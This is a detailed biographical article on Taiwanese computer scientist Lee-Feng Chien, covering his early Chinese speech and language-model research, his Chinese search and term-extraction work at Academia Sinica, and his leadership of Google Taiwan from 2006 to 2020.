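# Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰): career from Academia Sinica to Google Taiwan and after

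## Doctorate and early work on Chinese language models, to 1993

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who worked on Chinese language processing and web search and later ran Google's office in Taiwan. He received his doctorate from National Taiwan University in 1991. From 1993 to 2006 he held research posts at the Institute of Information Science (IIS) of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, and from 2003 he was also the institute's deputy director. He also taught information management at National Taiwan University, starting in 2000 according to a speaker biography from National Pingtung University of Science and Technology (*企業 AI 賦能與未來人才*), or in 2001 according to Taiwan AI Academy's *AI Policy, Taiwan's Choices* (2025). He was managing director of Google Taiwan from 2006 to 2020. Since then he has sat on company boards, including that of the AI company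 Appier, and has advised Taiwan's cabinet on economic development.

### Words that sound alike, text without spaces

Chien's early research was part of a long project at National Taiwan University to let people dictate Chinese to a computer, at a time when typing Chinese characters was still difficult. *Golden Mandarin (II)*, a 1993 paper by Lee, Tseng and colleagues including Chien, describes one of the project's dictation machines. It reports that Mandarin has at least 10,000 commonly used characters, each one syllable long, but only 1,302 different syllables, even when syllables that differ only in tone are counted separately. A speech recogniser therefore has few sounds to learn, but each syllable corresponds to an average of seven or eight characters, so a machine could identify every syllable correctly and still be unable to determine which characters the speaker meant.

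Lin-Shan Lee (李琳山), in the lecture slides *Language Modelling*, gives two phrases that sound nearly alike: 電腦聽聲音, "the computer listens to sounds", and 店老天呻吟, roughly "shop old sky groan". Longer sentences multiply the possibilities. *An Augmented Chart Data Structure with Efficient Word Lattice Parsing Scheme*, a 1990 paper by Chien, Chen and Lee, discusses an eleven-syllable sentence meaning "you are a computer which can listen to Mandarin". The recogniser had found all eleven syllables and added a wrong second guess for only two of them, but the paper still counted 470 possible sentences.

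The other difficulty is that written Chinese has no spaces between words, which can be one character or several. Software has to cut a sentence into words before it can look them up or count them, and often more than one cut is defensible. Lee's slides show the same news text cut with two word lists, one of which treats 開車 ("to drive") as a single word while the other splits it into 開 ("operate") and 車 ("car"). Statistics about which word follows which depend on that choice.

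### The doctorate and a parser built on grammar alone

Chien's 1991 doctorate, in computer science and information engineering, was for research on Chinese language models, according to Taiwan AI Academy's biography. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, which lets a machine choose the most likely of several possible sentences. Neither that biography nor Academia Sinica's profile of Chien gives the thesis's title or supervisor. The closest guide to its contents is probably the papers Chien wrote in those years with Lin-Shan Lee, at the same university, and Keh-Jiann Chen, at the Academia Sinica institute that later hired Chien.

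One of these papers, *An Efficient Natural Language Processing System Specially Designed for the Chinese Language* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 1991), with Chien as a co-author, describes a parser that uses no probabilities. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. This one relies on the position of each phrase's head, the word that fixes the phrase's grammatical behaviour, such as the noun in a noun phrase. English heads appear in various positions, but Chinese heads nearly always come first or last. The parser can therefore start from the heads and search in only one direction, rightwards from a head that opens its phrase and leftwards from one that closes it.

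Before each search, the parser also consults a table of which kinds of word can begin or end each kind of phrase. In the Chinese for "hit children", for example, the verb needs a noun phrase on its right, and "children" can begin one, so the parser runs that search. The noun could in principle have a modifier on its left, but a verb like "hit" cannot end such a modifier, so the parser skips that search.

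Lee and colleagues tried the parser on 241 sentences from Taiwanese high-school textbooks and got correct structures for 200, or 83%. For those 200, the average time per sentence on an IBM PC/AT fell from 8.2 seconds with ordinary left-to-right parsing to 3.1 seconds. The dictionary held 1,120 words, but the researchers thought a practical system would need at least 80,000. The program that split sentences into words also made mistakes that people had to correct by hand.

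### Joining grammar to probabilities

Speech is harder than text for a grammar-based parser because many wrong readings of the same syllables are grammatical. Statistical models are useful for assessing neighbouring words but poor for assessing whether a whole sentence is coherent. Derouault and Merialdo combined the two approaches in 1986, but they computed a grammatical and a statistical probability separately and multiplied them at the end. *A Preference-first Language Processor Integrating the Unification Grammar and Markov Language Model* (Chien, Chen and Lee, 1991) used both in a single search, so that the probabilities guided the grammatical analysis as it proceeded.

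The recogniser first turns the sound into a word lattice, a set of candidate words, each with its start and end time. Candidates can cover the same stretch of sound or partly overlap. *An augmented chart data structure with efficient word lattice parsing scheme* (Chien, Lee and Chen, 1991) gives an English example containing "Tad", "made", "does", "us", "this" and "the". Five sequences fit the timing, but only "Tad does this" is a sentence.

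The program then copies the lattice onto a chart, the parser's record of every piece of a sentence that it has finished or begun. Established charts assumed a fixed sequence of known words. Chien's version adds links between words that could follow one another even if one does not start exactly when the other ends. The advantage is that the parser builds each piece once, however many candidate sentences share it. For the eleven-syllable sentence about the computer, Chien and colleagues report 58,132 chart entries with conventional parsing and 925 with their method.

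In a unification grammar, every word carries a set of features, such as its category and the kinds of object it takes, and a rule can combine two words or phrases only if their features agree. This excludes impossible combinations but does not show which of the possible ones a speaker is likely to have meant.

That is the job of the Markov model. In principle the probability of a sentence depends on every word given all the words before it, but even a moderate vocabulary would then require more numbers than anyone could estimate or store. A first-order Markov model, also called a bigram model, looks back one word only:

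P(w1 … wn) ≈ P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w2) × … × P(wn | wn−1)

Here P(w2 | w1) is the probability that w2 comes next after w1, and the researchers estimated it by counting adjacent words in a body of text. The clearest account of how this fits into the parsing is in a 1990 conference paper by Chien, Chen and Lee, in *An Augmented Chart Parsing Algorithm Integrating Unification Grammar and Markov Language Model*. When a piece A joins a piece B on its right, the new piece gets the probability

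P(AB) = P(A) × P(B) × P(first word of B | last word of A) ÷ P(first word of B)

The division and the conditional term replace the probability that B's first word had on its own with its probability after A. Each join takes only two multiplications and one division, so the parser never has to rescore a whole sentence.

The parser uses best-first search, keeping a list of possible joins ranked by probability and always carrying out the top one. It stops at the first complete grammatical sentence with a satisfactory probability, which may not be the most probable sentence in the lattice. Chien and colleagues accepted that risk because searching the entire lattice took too long.

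### A worked example

Suppose a speaker says *tā bèi gōngshì*, and the first word is 他 ("he"). The syllable *bèi* could be 背 ("memorise") or 被, which marks a passive, much like English "by", and needs a verb later in the sentence. *Gōngshì* could be 公式 ("formula"), 公事 ("official business") or 攻勢 ("offensive", in the military sense), which makes six candidates in total. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, with P(他) set at 0.02.

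| Candidate | Literal sense | Grammatical? | P(2nd word given 1st) | P(3rd word given 2nd) | Product, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 他 背 公式 | he memorises formula | yes | 0.003 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 他 背 公事 | he memorises official business | yes | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 他 背 攻勢 | he memorises offensive | yes | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| 他 被 公式 | he by formula | no | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.3 |
| 他 被 公事 | he by official business | no | 0.03 | 0.0002 | 0.12 |
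| 他 被 攻勢 | he by offensive | no | 0.03 | 0.003 | 1.8 |

The Markov model alone selects the last row, because "by" is common after "he" and "offensive" is plausible after "by". It cannot detect that the sentence has no verb. The grammar alone rules out the last three rows but provides no basis for choosing among the first three. Together they select "he memorises formulas".

Best-first search reduces the number of phrases the parser has to build. If 背 on its own has a probability of 0.001, the phrase 背公式 scores 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, well above the other two phrases that begin with 背, so the parser builds it before them. Joining 他 to it gives 0.02 × 0.00002 × (0.003 ÷ 0.001), which is the 1.2 millionths in the table. The sentence is then complete, so the parser can stop without building the other two phrases. It may well have already joined 被 and 攻勢 into a phrase, but that phrase has no verb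 to attach to and cannot become part of a sentence.

### The tests and what they are worth

For the 1991 tests, Chien and colleagues took a lexicon of 1,550 words from Taiwanese primary-school textbooks, wrote about 60 grammar rules, and trained the Markov model on the same textbooks after dividing the sentences into words. They drew 200 test sentences at random from 20 articles in magazines, newspapers and books. They scored the output by the average percentage of correct words, and again ran the tests on an IBM PC/AT.

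| Method | Words correct | Pieces built per sentence | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar alone, random choice among grammatical sentences | 73.8% | 305.9 | 25 |
| Markov model alone | 82.2% | not given | 3 |
| Both, whole lattice parsed | 98.3% | 305.9 | 25 |
| Both, most probable piece first, first sentence accepted | 96.0% | 152.4 | 12 |
| Both, longest piece first, first sentence accepted | 85.8% | 70.2 | 4 |
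| Both, longest piece first, best of first three sentences | 93.8% | 91.0 | 5 |

The third row is the strongest evidence for combining the grammar with the Markov model. With the same grammar and the same number of pieces, using the Markov model to choose among the results raised accuracy from 73.8% to 98.3%. The remaining rows are attempts to keep that gain at an acceptable speed. Ranking pieces by probability alone halved the work, but every extra word multiplies the score by a number below one, so short pieces nearly always outrank long ones and the parser builds many short wrong ones first. As pieces get longer, the probabilities of wrong ones fall much faster than those of correct ones, which makes long wrong pieces easier to identify.

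The researchers ranked pieces by length first and ranked those of equal length by probability. This was fast, but accuracy dropped to 85.8%. They then noticed that when the first sentence produced was wrong, the right one was very often the second or third. Waiting for three sentences and choosing the most probable took about one second longer and brought accuracy back to 93.8%. *A Best-First Language Processing Model* (Chien, Chen and Lee, 1993), the journal paper that followed, reports this as its main result. Compared with the Markov model alone, the method cut the share of wrong words from 17.8% to 6.2% but took two seconds longer per sentence.

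The test conditions favored the system. The lexicon already contained every word in the test sentences, and newspaper prose limited to 1,550 primary-school words is probably simple. Chien and colleagues argue that the extra wrong candidates introduced by a very large vocabulary would not hurt the method. Their reasoning is sensible, since a wrong word does harm only if it is both probable and grammatical in its position, but a test with 1,550 words could not show whether they were right.

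A Markov model of this kind is a table of counts for pairs of adjacent words, so it predicts each word only from the one before it. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word from thousands of preceding words, using billions of numerical settings learned from far more text, and it needs no separately written grammar.

### From the laboratory to a dictation machine

Golden Mandarin (II) applied some of these ideas to a full vocabulary. Lee and colleagues cite the best-first paper as evidence that grammatical knowledge helps a statistical model. They kept the word lattice but replaced the full sentence grammar with simple rules for forming compounds, such as "pig" plus "meat" making "pork". These rules shortened the lexicon and removed many false candidates early.

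They also changed the probabilities, counting pairs of characters instead of pairs of words. A table pairing 100,000 words with each other would have needed ten billion entries, too large for the single chip they were using, while a table of character pairs needs a hundred million. They applied the character counts only where one candidate word meets the next. They trained the model on 6 million characters of newspapers, magazines and other text, and report about 95% of characters correct at 0.36 seconds each. Speakers had to train the machine to their own voices and pronounce each syllable separately.

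Academia Sinica's employment record for Chien begins in July 1993, when he became an assistant research fellow, and the later speaker biographies also go straight from the doctorate to 1993. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Lee-Feng Chien*, lists papers for 1990, 1991 and 1993 but none for 1992. Golden Mandarin (II) provides the only clue to where he was between the degree and his first listed post. It gives his affiliation as the university's computer science department, which suggests that he stayed there after graduating, but it does not give his position.

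## Research on Chinese search at Academia Sinica, 1993 to 2006

Chien became an associate research fellow at Academia Sinica's IIS in September 1998, after serving as an assistant research fellow, and a research fellow in 2005. Chien was also its deputy director from August 2003 to February 2006. Academia Sinica dates Chien's joint professorship in information management at National Taiwan University to March 2005, but some speaker biographies give 2000 or 2001, which may refer to a more junior post there. Chien also consulted for Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing.

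At the institute, Chien turned mainly to information retrieval, the study of how to find the documents in a large collection that answer a query. He also continued his work on speech, and dblp lists papers he wrote with Lin-Shan Lee from 1995 to 2000 on searching Chinese text and recordings by voice.

### Csmart

Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the designer of a Chinese search system has to decide whether to index characters or words. In the lecture slides *Information Retrieval Techniques for Spoken Language Processing*, Chien (2002) lists the drawbacks of both. A character index needs no dictionary, but it is large and slow, and it produces false matches when neighbouring characters happen to form an unrelated word. For example, a search for 台大, the short name of National Taiwan University, would also match 一台大電腦, "a large computer". A word index avoids this only if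 software has divided the text correctly, and it has trouble with names missing from its dictionary.

Chien's answer was Csmart, which used single characters and pairs of adjacent characters. He presented the research behind it in *Fast and Quasi-Natural Language Search for Gigabits of Chinese Texts* at the 1995 meeting of SIGIR, the main international conference on information retrieval. Csmart searched in two stages using signatures. A signature is a short string of bits that stands for a document, and each character or pair in the document switches on certain bits. A program can convert a query into bits in the same way and quickly rule out documents whose signatures do not fit. Different characters can switch on the same bit, so some of the remaining documents are false matches, and a signature system normally checks the text of the remaining documents to find them.

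Csmart also allowed fuzzy search, which accepts documents that only partly match a query. This helps when people type a whole phrase or question, which few documents will repeat exactly. Chien considered the design suitable for collections that were not too large.

The institute transferred Csmart to Taiwanese industry in 1995 and 1996. Chien, Chen and colleagues (1996) described a later version for the internet in *尋易(Csmart-Ⅱ)*. *Important Issues on Chinese Information Retrieval*, by Chien and Pu (1996), draws on the experience of building Csmart to discuss requirements that designers of Chinese search systems often neglected. According to Chien's profile at the institute, the 1995 paper was, to his knowledge, the first on Chinese text retrieval at SIGIR.

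### Finding terms that are in no dictionary

About half of web queries were names of people and companies, according to Chien's slides, and new names appear constantly. Chien therefore looked for a way to find names and other terms in a text automatically. Chien, Huang and Chien (1997), in *Pat-tree-based Keyword Extraction for Chinese Information Retrieval*, introduced the method at SIGIR, and a journal version followed in 1999. (dblp credits the 1997 paper to Lee-Feng Chien alone.)

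The method starts by building a PAT tree, an index of every position in a text. Chen, Tsuei and Chien, in *PAT-Trees with the Deletion Function as the Learning Device for Linguistic Patterns* (1998), trace the idea to an indexing scheme called PATRICIA, which Morrison published in 1968 and Gonnet extended to running text in 1987. Chien's slides illustrate it with a tiny text consisting of 個人電腦 ("personal computer") and 人腦 ("human brain"). It has six characters, so there are six places to start reading:

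個人電腦 / 人電腦 / 電腦 / 腦 / 人腦 / 腦

Any string of characters in the text is the beginning of at least one of these entries, so the program can count how often a string occurs by counting the entries that begin with it. Two entries begin with 人, so 人 occurs twice, while 電腦 ("computer") occurs once.

The tree keeps entries with the same beginning together. A computer stores each of these characters as 16 bits, and each branching point tests the first bit at which the entries below it differ. In the example, bit 4 separates the entries beginning with 個 or 人 from those beginning with 電 or 腦, and bit 5 separates 個 from 人. The two entries that begin with 人 first differ at bit 24, in their second character. The tree also stores counts at its branching points, so the program can look up the frequency of a string without rereading the text.

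A repeated string is not necessarily a term. In articles about personal computers, the meaningless fragment 人電腦 occurs at least as often as 個人電腦. Chien's method therefore tests whether the parts of a string belong together. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *Accessor Variety Criteria for Chinese Word Extraction*, give the score as

SE(c) = P(c) ÷ (P(a) + P(b) − P(c))

Here c is the candidate string, a is the string without its last character, b is the string without its first character, and P is the relative frequency of each. The denominator covers all the places where a or b occurs, and the subtraction keeps the places where they form c from being counted twice. The score is the share of those places where the whole string occurs. It reaches 1 if a and b never occur outside c.

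Take 曹雪芹 (Cao Xueqin), the author of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Yang and Li (2002), in *Chinese Keyword Extraction Based on Max-duplicated Strings of the Documents*, counted this name 350 times in a large collection of news and novels, and other names beginning with 曹雪 41 times. That makes 391 occurrences of 曹雪. They give no count for 雪芹, so suppose that it occurs 360 times. All the frequencies have practically the same total, so the counts can replace them:

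SE(曹雪芹) = 350 ÷ (391 + 360 − 350) = 350 ÷ 401 ≈ 0.87

Such a high score suggests that the three characters form a unit. The method also examines what appears on either side of a string. Chien's example is 新加坡 ("Singapore"), which can follow "arrive in" or "visit" and precede "government". Variety on both sides is a sign that the string is complete. The fragment 新加 would usually have 坡 after it, so the program should extend it.

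The slides give results for a later version, which processed documents one at a time and added terms as it found them. Its significance score must have used a different scale, since the thresholds are above 1. Chien ran it on 1,872 abstracts of political news from July 1997. Precision is the share of extracted strings that were correct terms, and recall is the share of all correct terms that the program found.

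| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Correct terms | Of these, not in the dictionary | All strings extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1,374 | 297 | 2,291 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1,135 | 258 | 1,455 |
| 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 593 | 172 | 723 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 184 | 66 | 214 |

A threshold of 2 looks like the best compromise, because higher thresholds gain little precision and lose most of the terms. Even at 2, the program missed more than half of the terms. On average, a term had to occur about nine times before the program could extract it. This is a serious limitation for news, where an important name may appear only once or twice. Chien describes low-frequency terms as an open problem in his slides.

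Chien and colleagues reported using the method to classify documents, index books and improve searches with terms from documents a user had marked relevant. In *Recent results on domain-specific term extraction from online Chinese text resources* (1999), Chien and three co-authors proposed a "live dictionary" that would grow as the indexed texts changed.

### Criticism of the method

Yang and Li used 曹雪芹 as an example to show a weakness. Less famous people, such as 曹雪涛 (Cao Xuetao), share the first two characters of the novelist's name. Even if all 41 other occurrences belonged to one person, and the last two characters of that person's name never appeared elsewhere, the score would be only 41 ÷ 391, or about 0.10. To address this, Yang and Li built a separate PAT tree for each document, so that a name repeated within one article could stand out.

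Ong and Chen (1999), in *Updateable PAT-Tree Approach to Chinese Key Phrase Extraction using Mutual Information*, raised another objection, that existing methods extracted incomplete phrases because they could not update frequencies after each extraction. Presumably, once a program has accepted 個人電腦, it should stop counting the same occurrences as evidence for 人電腦. In their experiment, recall rose from 0.19 with Chien's method to 0.43 with theirs, and precision from 0.52 to 0.70. The precision of 0.52 is below every value in Chien's own table, so either the texts were harder or the method performed worse when others used it. A strict threshold could explain the low recall, since Chien's own recall varied from 0.07 to 0.53 with the threshold, but it should also have raised precision.

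Li, Wang and colleagues objected in *News-Oriented Keyword Indexing with Maximum Entropy Principle* (2003) that a PAT tree takes a lot of space and time to build. They compared three methods on 37 news articles. Chien's method had an average recall of 0.30, against 0.47 for their statistical model and 0.52 for a set of hand-tuned rules. Precision was similar for all three, between 0.42 and 0.46. The task suited Chien's method less well than the one in the table above, because it was to pick the few keywords that an expert would assign to a single article, and some of those are names that occur only once.

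Chen, Tsuei and Chien had already worked on the memory problem in 1998. When their tree was full, the program examined the next 200 entries and deleted the least frequent. They tested this on the roughly 1.18 million different pairs of adjacent words in a corpus of 3.5 million words. The tree retained 85% of the pairs that occurred more than 20 times when it had room for one sixty-fourth of all the pairs, and 99.95% when it had room for one sixteenth. Deleting entries let the program process unlimited text, but it tended to lose rare strings, which the method already had difficulty with.

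Feng and colleagues later scored strings by the variety of their neighbouring characters instead of by frequency. They counted the different characters that came before a string and the different characters that came after it, and used the smaller count as its score. With a threshold of three, a string that occurs only three times can pass if the characters on both sides differ each time. That threshold gave a precision of 84% on a small collection of news.

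### Translations from links

People who search in one language often want pages or pictures in another, but dictionaries are of limited help in translating their queries. Lu, Chien and Lee report in *LiveTrans* (2003) that general English-Chinese dictionaries lacked 74% of the 20,000 most frequent queries at Dreamer, a Taiwanese search engine. Lee here is Hsi-Jian Lee of National Chiao Tung University.

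Their solution was to use anchor text, the clickable words of a web link. Sites in many countries link to Yahoo's home page, for instance, and some of them write "Yahoo" while others write 雅虎. If two terms in different languages often appear in links to the same pages, one is probably a translation of the other. For a query s and a possible translation t, the score is

S(s, t) = Σ P(s|u) P(t|u) P(u) ÷ Σ [P(s|u) + P(t|u) − P(s|u) P(t|u)] P(u)

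The sums run over all pages u. P(s|u) is the share of links to page u that contain s, and P(u) is that page's share of all the links, so popular pages have more influence. As in the keyword score, the numerator measures how often both terms are present, and the denominator measures how often at least one is. Multiplying P(s|u) by P(t|u) assumes that the two terms occur independently among the links to a given page.

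In an invented example, 80 links point to page A and 20 to page B, and half of the links to each page contain "Yahoo". A quarter of the links to A contain 雅虎, and none of the links to B do. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1 and the denominator is (0.625 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6, so 雅虎 scores 0.17. If 搜尋引擎 ("search engine") appears in a tenth of the links to each page, it scores 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 0.09, so the program ranks 雅虎 higher.

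In a test described in Chien's slides, the program used links from nearly two million Taiwanese web pages to suggest translations for 622 popular English queries. Its top suggestion was correct for 53% of the queries, and a correct translation was among its first ten for 85%. Without giving popular pages extra influence, the program still got 51% right. A version whose scoring formula divided only by the frequency of the query got 44% right, probably because it favoured common words that appear in links to almost everything. In another comparison, a dictionary alone supplied a correct translation for 30.5% of queries, links alone put one first for 57%, and the two together did so for 74%.

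For some pairs of languages, few web pages are linked to in both. In papers published in 2002 and 2004, Lu, Chien and Lee addressed this by translating through a third language. Sony, for example, is 新力 in Taiwan and ソニー in Japan. A program can match 新力 with "Sony" and then "Sony" with ソニー, even if few pages have links with both names. An ambiguous word in the third language could lead to the wrong translation.

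### The LiveTrans tests

LiveTrans was an experimental search service that suggested translations of search terms and then retrieved web pages and images in the other language. This could produce many more results. A search for images of the Louvre found hundreds with its Chinese name and hundreds of thousands with its English name.

Collecting enough pages for link mining took a lot of resources, so LiveTrans also used the results of existing search engines. Chinese pages often include an English name beside its Chinese equivalent. One technique, a chi-square test, used a search engine's page counts to measure whether two terms appeared together more often than chance would explain. Another compared the popular search terms that appeared around each term, which helped with rare names that seldom appear on the same page as their translations. To combine these techniques with link mining,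 the program ranked the candidate translations by each method, divided the method's weight by the candidate's rank, and added up each candidate's scores.

| Test | Top suggestion correct | Correct translation in first five |
|---|---|---|
| 430 popular Chinese queries, links only | 66.5% | 78.1% |
| The same queries, all methods | 67.4% | 86.7% |
| English versions of those queries, all methods | 59.4% | 76.2% |
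| 50 names of scientists, English to Chinese | 40% | 60% |
| 50 names of diseases, English to Chinese | 44% | 70% |

For Chinese queries, the search results improved the accuracy of the top suggestion by less than one percentage point. But they brought many more correct translations into the top five, which is useful in a service where people choose from a list.

LiveTrans's results for the names of scientists and diseases are a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar queries than its results for the 430 popular queries. The researchers had selected the popular queries because both the Chinese and English versions appeared in search logs, and the program drew its candidate translations from the same logs, so its vocabulary already included the right answers. Many of the names of scientists and diseases were not in the logs, and the program had to find their Chinese versions in running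 text. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that LiveTrans was less reliable for terms of several words and that the full combination of methods was too slow to run while a user waited. They offered a faster, slightly less accurate mode and prepared translations for logged queries in advance.

### Grouping queries and classifying text

Chien also used query logs, a search engine's records of what its users typed, to work out which searches were related. Queries averaged only three or four Chinese characters, too little text to compare directly. For each query, a program collected the terms that appeared in a search engine's top results, then measured how similar these lists were. It built groups of related queries by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. One of the resulting groups contained the names of two airlines with the words for "airline" and "aviation", and another contained "job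 hunting", "CV" and the name of a recruitment site. LiveClassifier, which Chien presented with Chien-Chung Huang and Shui-Lung Chuang in 2004, sorted texts into topics. Such programs normally learn from examples that people have labelled, but LiveClassifier gathered its training texts from the web.

### Awards and editorial work

In 1997 the Taipei chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery gave Chien its first K. T. Li Distinguished Young Scholar Award, for his contributions to Chinese information retrieval. *Automatic Acquisition of Phrasal Knowledge for English-Chinese Bilingual Information Retrieval* (Lee and Chien, 1998), a poster written with his institute colleague Ming-Jer Lee, won SIGIR's best poster award for late-breaking research. It described early work on extracting phrases and their translations from bilingual texts. Chien later turned to web links for the same purpose.

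Chien served on SIGIR's programme committee six times and on the steering committee of a workshop on information retrieval with Asian languages. Chien became an associate editor of *Computational Linguistics and Chinese Language Processing* in 1998 and of *ACM Transactions on Asian Language Information Processing* in 2000, and sat on the editorial board of *Information Processing and Management* until 2001. Chien was also one of four editors of *Recent Trends in Computational Terminology*, a 2004 special issue of the journal *Terminology*.

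## Leading Google Taiwan, 2006 to 2020

On 31 March 2006, the month after Chien's term as deputy director of the IIS ended, Google announced that it would open a research and development centre in Taiwan and had hired Chien to run it (*Google to open R&D center in Taiwan*, DIGITIMES and Neowin). The centre was to work mainly on the Chinese market. Kai-Fu Lee, then Google's vice-president for engineering and president of Google Greater China, said that the company wanted local talent to improve the quality and quantity of its research. Lee described Chien as one of the top experts in information retrieval and therefore the right person for the job.

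Chien's research on Chinese search was close to what Google needed for Chinese-speaking users. He said the centre would let Google recruit and train a new group of engineers, whose products would serve Chinese users first but also people elsewhere.

### The first ten engineers

The office opened with Chien as its only employee, and hiring was slow. In June 2006 DIGITIMES reported that the centre had chosen two or three engineers from more than 1,000 applicants. By August it had hired ten of 170 to 200 candidates, or 5% to 6%, according to figures Chien gave Chung for *Google Taiwan R&D center choosy in recruiting*. The August total is much lower than the number of applicants reported in June, so it probably covers only people Google had shortlisted or interviewed.

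Chen and Hwang reported in *Google Taiwan R&D center debuts engineering staff* that Google introduced its initial staff of ten engineers to the press on 18 December. The number was the same as in August, so the centre had apparently not grown during the autumn. Google also said it was looking for Taiwanese partners to help offer products for a worldwide niche, which was already a wider aim than serving the Chinese market.

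A separate operation sold advertising and other services. In *Rebecca Kuei leaves Google*, Leung (2009) reported the departure of Kuei, the head of sales and business development for Hong Kong and Taiwan, after more than two years at the company. She had overseen business development in Taiwan for iGoogle, a customisable home page.

### Chrome, Android and the data centre

Taiwan's electronics companies build, and in some cases design, many of the world's computers and phones for brands that sell them under their own names. This gave Google a reason, largely unrelated to the Chinese language, to employ engineers there. In 2011, Google announced a Taipei research centre for Chrome OS, a laptop operating system built around its Chrome web browser. Focus Taiwan's *Google to build new research center in Taiwan for Chrome OS* (2011) dates the announcement to 31 May.

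Sundar Pichai, then Google's senior vice-president for Chrome and later its chief executive, presented the plan at Computex, Taipei's computer trade fair. He said Google would hire more local engineers and wanted to develop Chrome OS with Taiwanese manufacturers, according to GMA News' *Google to build research center in Taiwan*. The Taipei staff would discuss features and technical details with the Chrome OS team worldwide. Samsung and the Taiwanese company Acer were due to release the first Chrome OS laptops, called Chromebooks, a few weeks later.

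Chien led the Chrome team in Taiwan, according to the Mash article *Google Taiwan's "No. 1 Employee," Jian Lifeng, joins the board of directors*. The office's engineers also worked on Android, Google's phone operating system. By 2018 Chien was describing the office as a contributor to products used worldwide, without mentioning Chinese search.

In September 2011 Google announced that it had acquired 15 hectares in Changhua County, on the coast about three hours from Taipei, to build one of its first data centres in Asia. It opened the site in December 2013 and put the total long-term investment at 600 million US dollars, according to Google's *Changhua County, Taiwan*. To save energy, the cooling system chills water at night, when the air is cooler, and stores it in insulated tanks for use during the day. In early 2019 Google agreed to buy the output of a 10-megawatt solar array in Tainan.

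In 2011 Google earned more than half of its revenue outside the United States, but 81% of its long-term assets were still inside the country. Daniel Alegre, its president for Asia-Pacific, said in April 2012 that many people in the region went online mainly by phone and that YouTube was becoming a large part of what they used. Nearby servers shorten the distance that video and other data have to travel. Alegre expected the data centre to have about 25 full-time workers, so it added much more to Google's computing capacity in Asia than to the size of the Taiwan office.

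### The HTC deal

The Taipei Times (2011) ranked the Taiwanese phone maker HTC as the world's fifth-largest smartphone brand. HTC's sales later fell sharply, but its engineers worked with Google on the Pixel, Google's own-brand phone. In September 2017 Google agreed to pay US$1.1 billion to take on part of HTC's phone development team and license some of its technology. Press reports at the time said about 2,000 people would move. Google (2018) welcomed them to its hardware division on 30 January 2018.

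Two months later, Chien (2018) wrote in *Supporting the growth of an Intelligent Taiwan* that Google had more than 2,000 employees in Taiwan. If the press reports were right, most of them had come from HTC. A later figure also suggests that the office was much smaller before the deal. Elmer Peng (2021), then Google's vice-president for hardware, who had also come from HTC, wrote in *Google Taiwan turns 15 with a new engineering hub* that the workforce had grown tenfold in five years. Even if it had reached 4,000 by January 2021, it would have been only about 400 in early 2016.

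The Taiwan office became Google's largest research centre in Asia through the HTC deal rather than gradual hiring. Chien wrote in 2018 that Taiwan had reached that position after the deal closed, and Google (2018) gave the same explanation on its Chinese-language blog. Some later biographies credit Chien instead. The HTC engineers did join an office that he had been building for twelve years, and without it Google might have been less willing to put so much of its hardware work in Taiwan.

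### Intelligent Taiwan

On 21 March 2018 Chien announced a programme called Intelligent Taiwan, which combined new jobs at Google with training for people outside the company. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that Google would hire at least 300 AI engineers. This seems overstated, since Chien said at the same press conference that the 300 vacancies included jobs in administration, software, hardware, cloud computing and the data centre. He called the hiring Google's largest recruitment drive in Taiwan. Google also planned a fourth phase of expansion at Changhua that year.

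The AI training relied largely on teachers. University professors, schoolteachers and other instructors would take Google's Machine Learning Crash Course, an introduction to programs that learn from data, and then teach students. Google also planned a five-day summer camp for students recommended by four leading universities. Chien said Taiwanese students had a good foundation in advanced technology but few chances to meet people who worked on it internationally. For digital marketing, Google offered a free online course in Chinese and planned classes in Taichung and Tainan.

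A year later, Chien (2019), in *More growth ahead in Taiwan*, reported that Google had met both training targets and set larger ones.

| Area | Target in March 2018 | Result reported in March 2019 | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital marketing | more than 50,000 businesses and students | 50,000 | another 100,000 people by 2020 |
| AI programming | more than 5,000 students | 5,000 | another 10,000 people by 2020 |
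| AI and cloud training for developers | none | none | 20,000 developers by 2020 |
| Jobs at Google Taiwan | more than 300 | not given | "hundreds" in 2019 |

These results are Google's own count of people trained. Chien did not report how long the training lasted, how many people finished it or whether it helped them find work, so the figures measure the programme's reach but not how much they learned.

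The most expensive of the new commitments was probably a campus in New Taipei City, the municipality that surrounds Taipei. It would bring teams together and give Google room to more than double its Taiwanese workforce. Google also promised more internships and closer work with university professors, and said it would encourage more women to apply for technical jobs.

Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese education organisation, a grant to provide online science and computing lessons for disadvantaged children and to train their teachers, especially in rural areas. Google and the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research published a report for companies that wanted to export, covering travel, mobile games, online shopping and technology in Southeast Asia. Google also added a job search feature to its search engine in Taiwan, using vacancies from several local recruitment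 sites.

Taiwan's vice-premier, Chen Chi-mai, attended the event and thanked Google for helping to lay a foundation for technological innovation, according to a government account, AI Taiwan's *Taiwan working with Google to create intelligent Taiwan* (2019).

### Chien's job and headquarters' decisions

Chien signed the 2018 and 2019 posts as "Engineering Director", but the Taipei Times called him managing director in 2018, and most later biographies use that title for the whole period from 2006 to 2020. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *1%使用者擁99%資源* uses the Chinese equivalent, 董事總經理. He may have held both titles, one for his engineering position and the other for heading the local office.

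Chien's title, managing director, can suggest more authority than he had. Mash describes him as responsible for Google Taiwan's operations and business planning, but Caixin Global's *Google Appoints New Chief to Oversee China Region* (2019) reports that Stanley Chen ran the Taiwan business for eight years before Google promoted him in June 2019, so he had held that job since about 2011. Kuei had run sales before 2009. Chien was most clearly responsible for the engineering teams and for representing the office in public.

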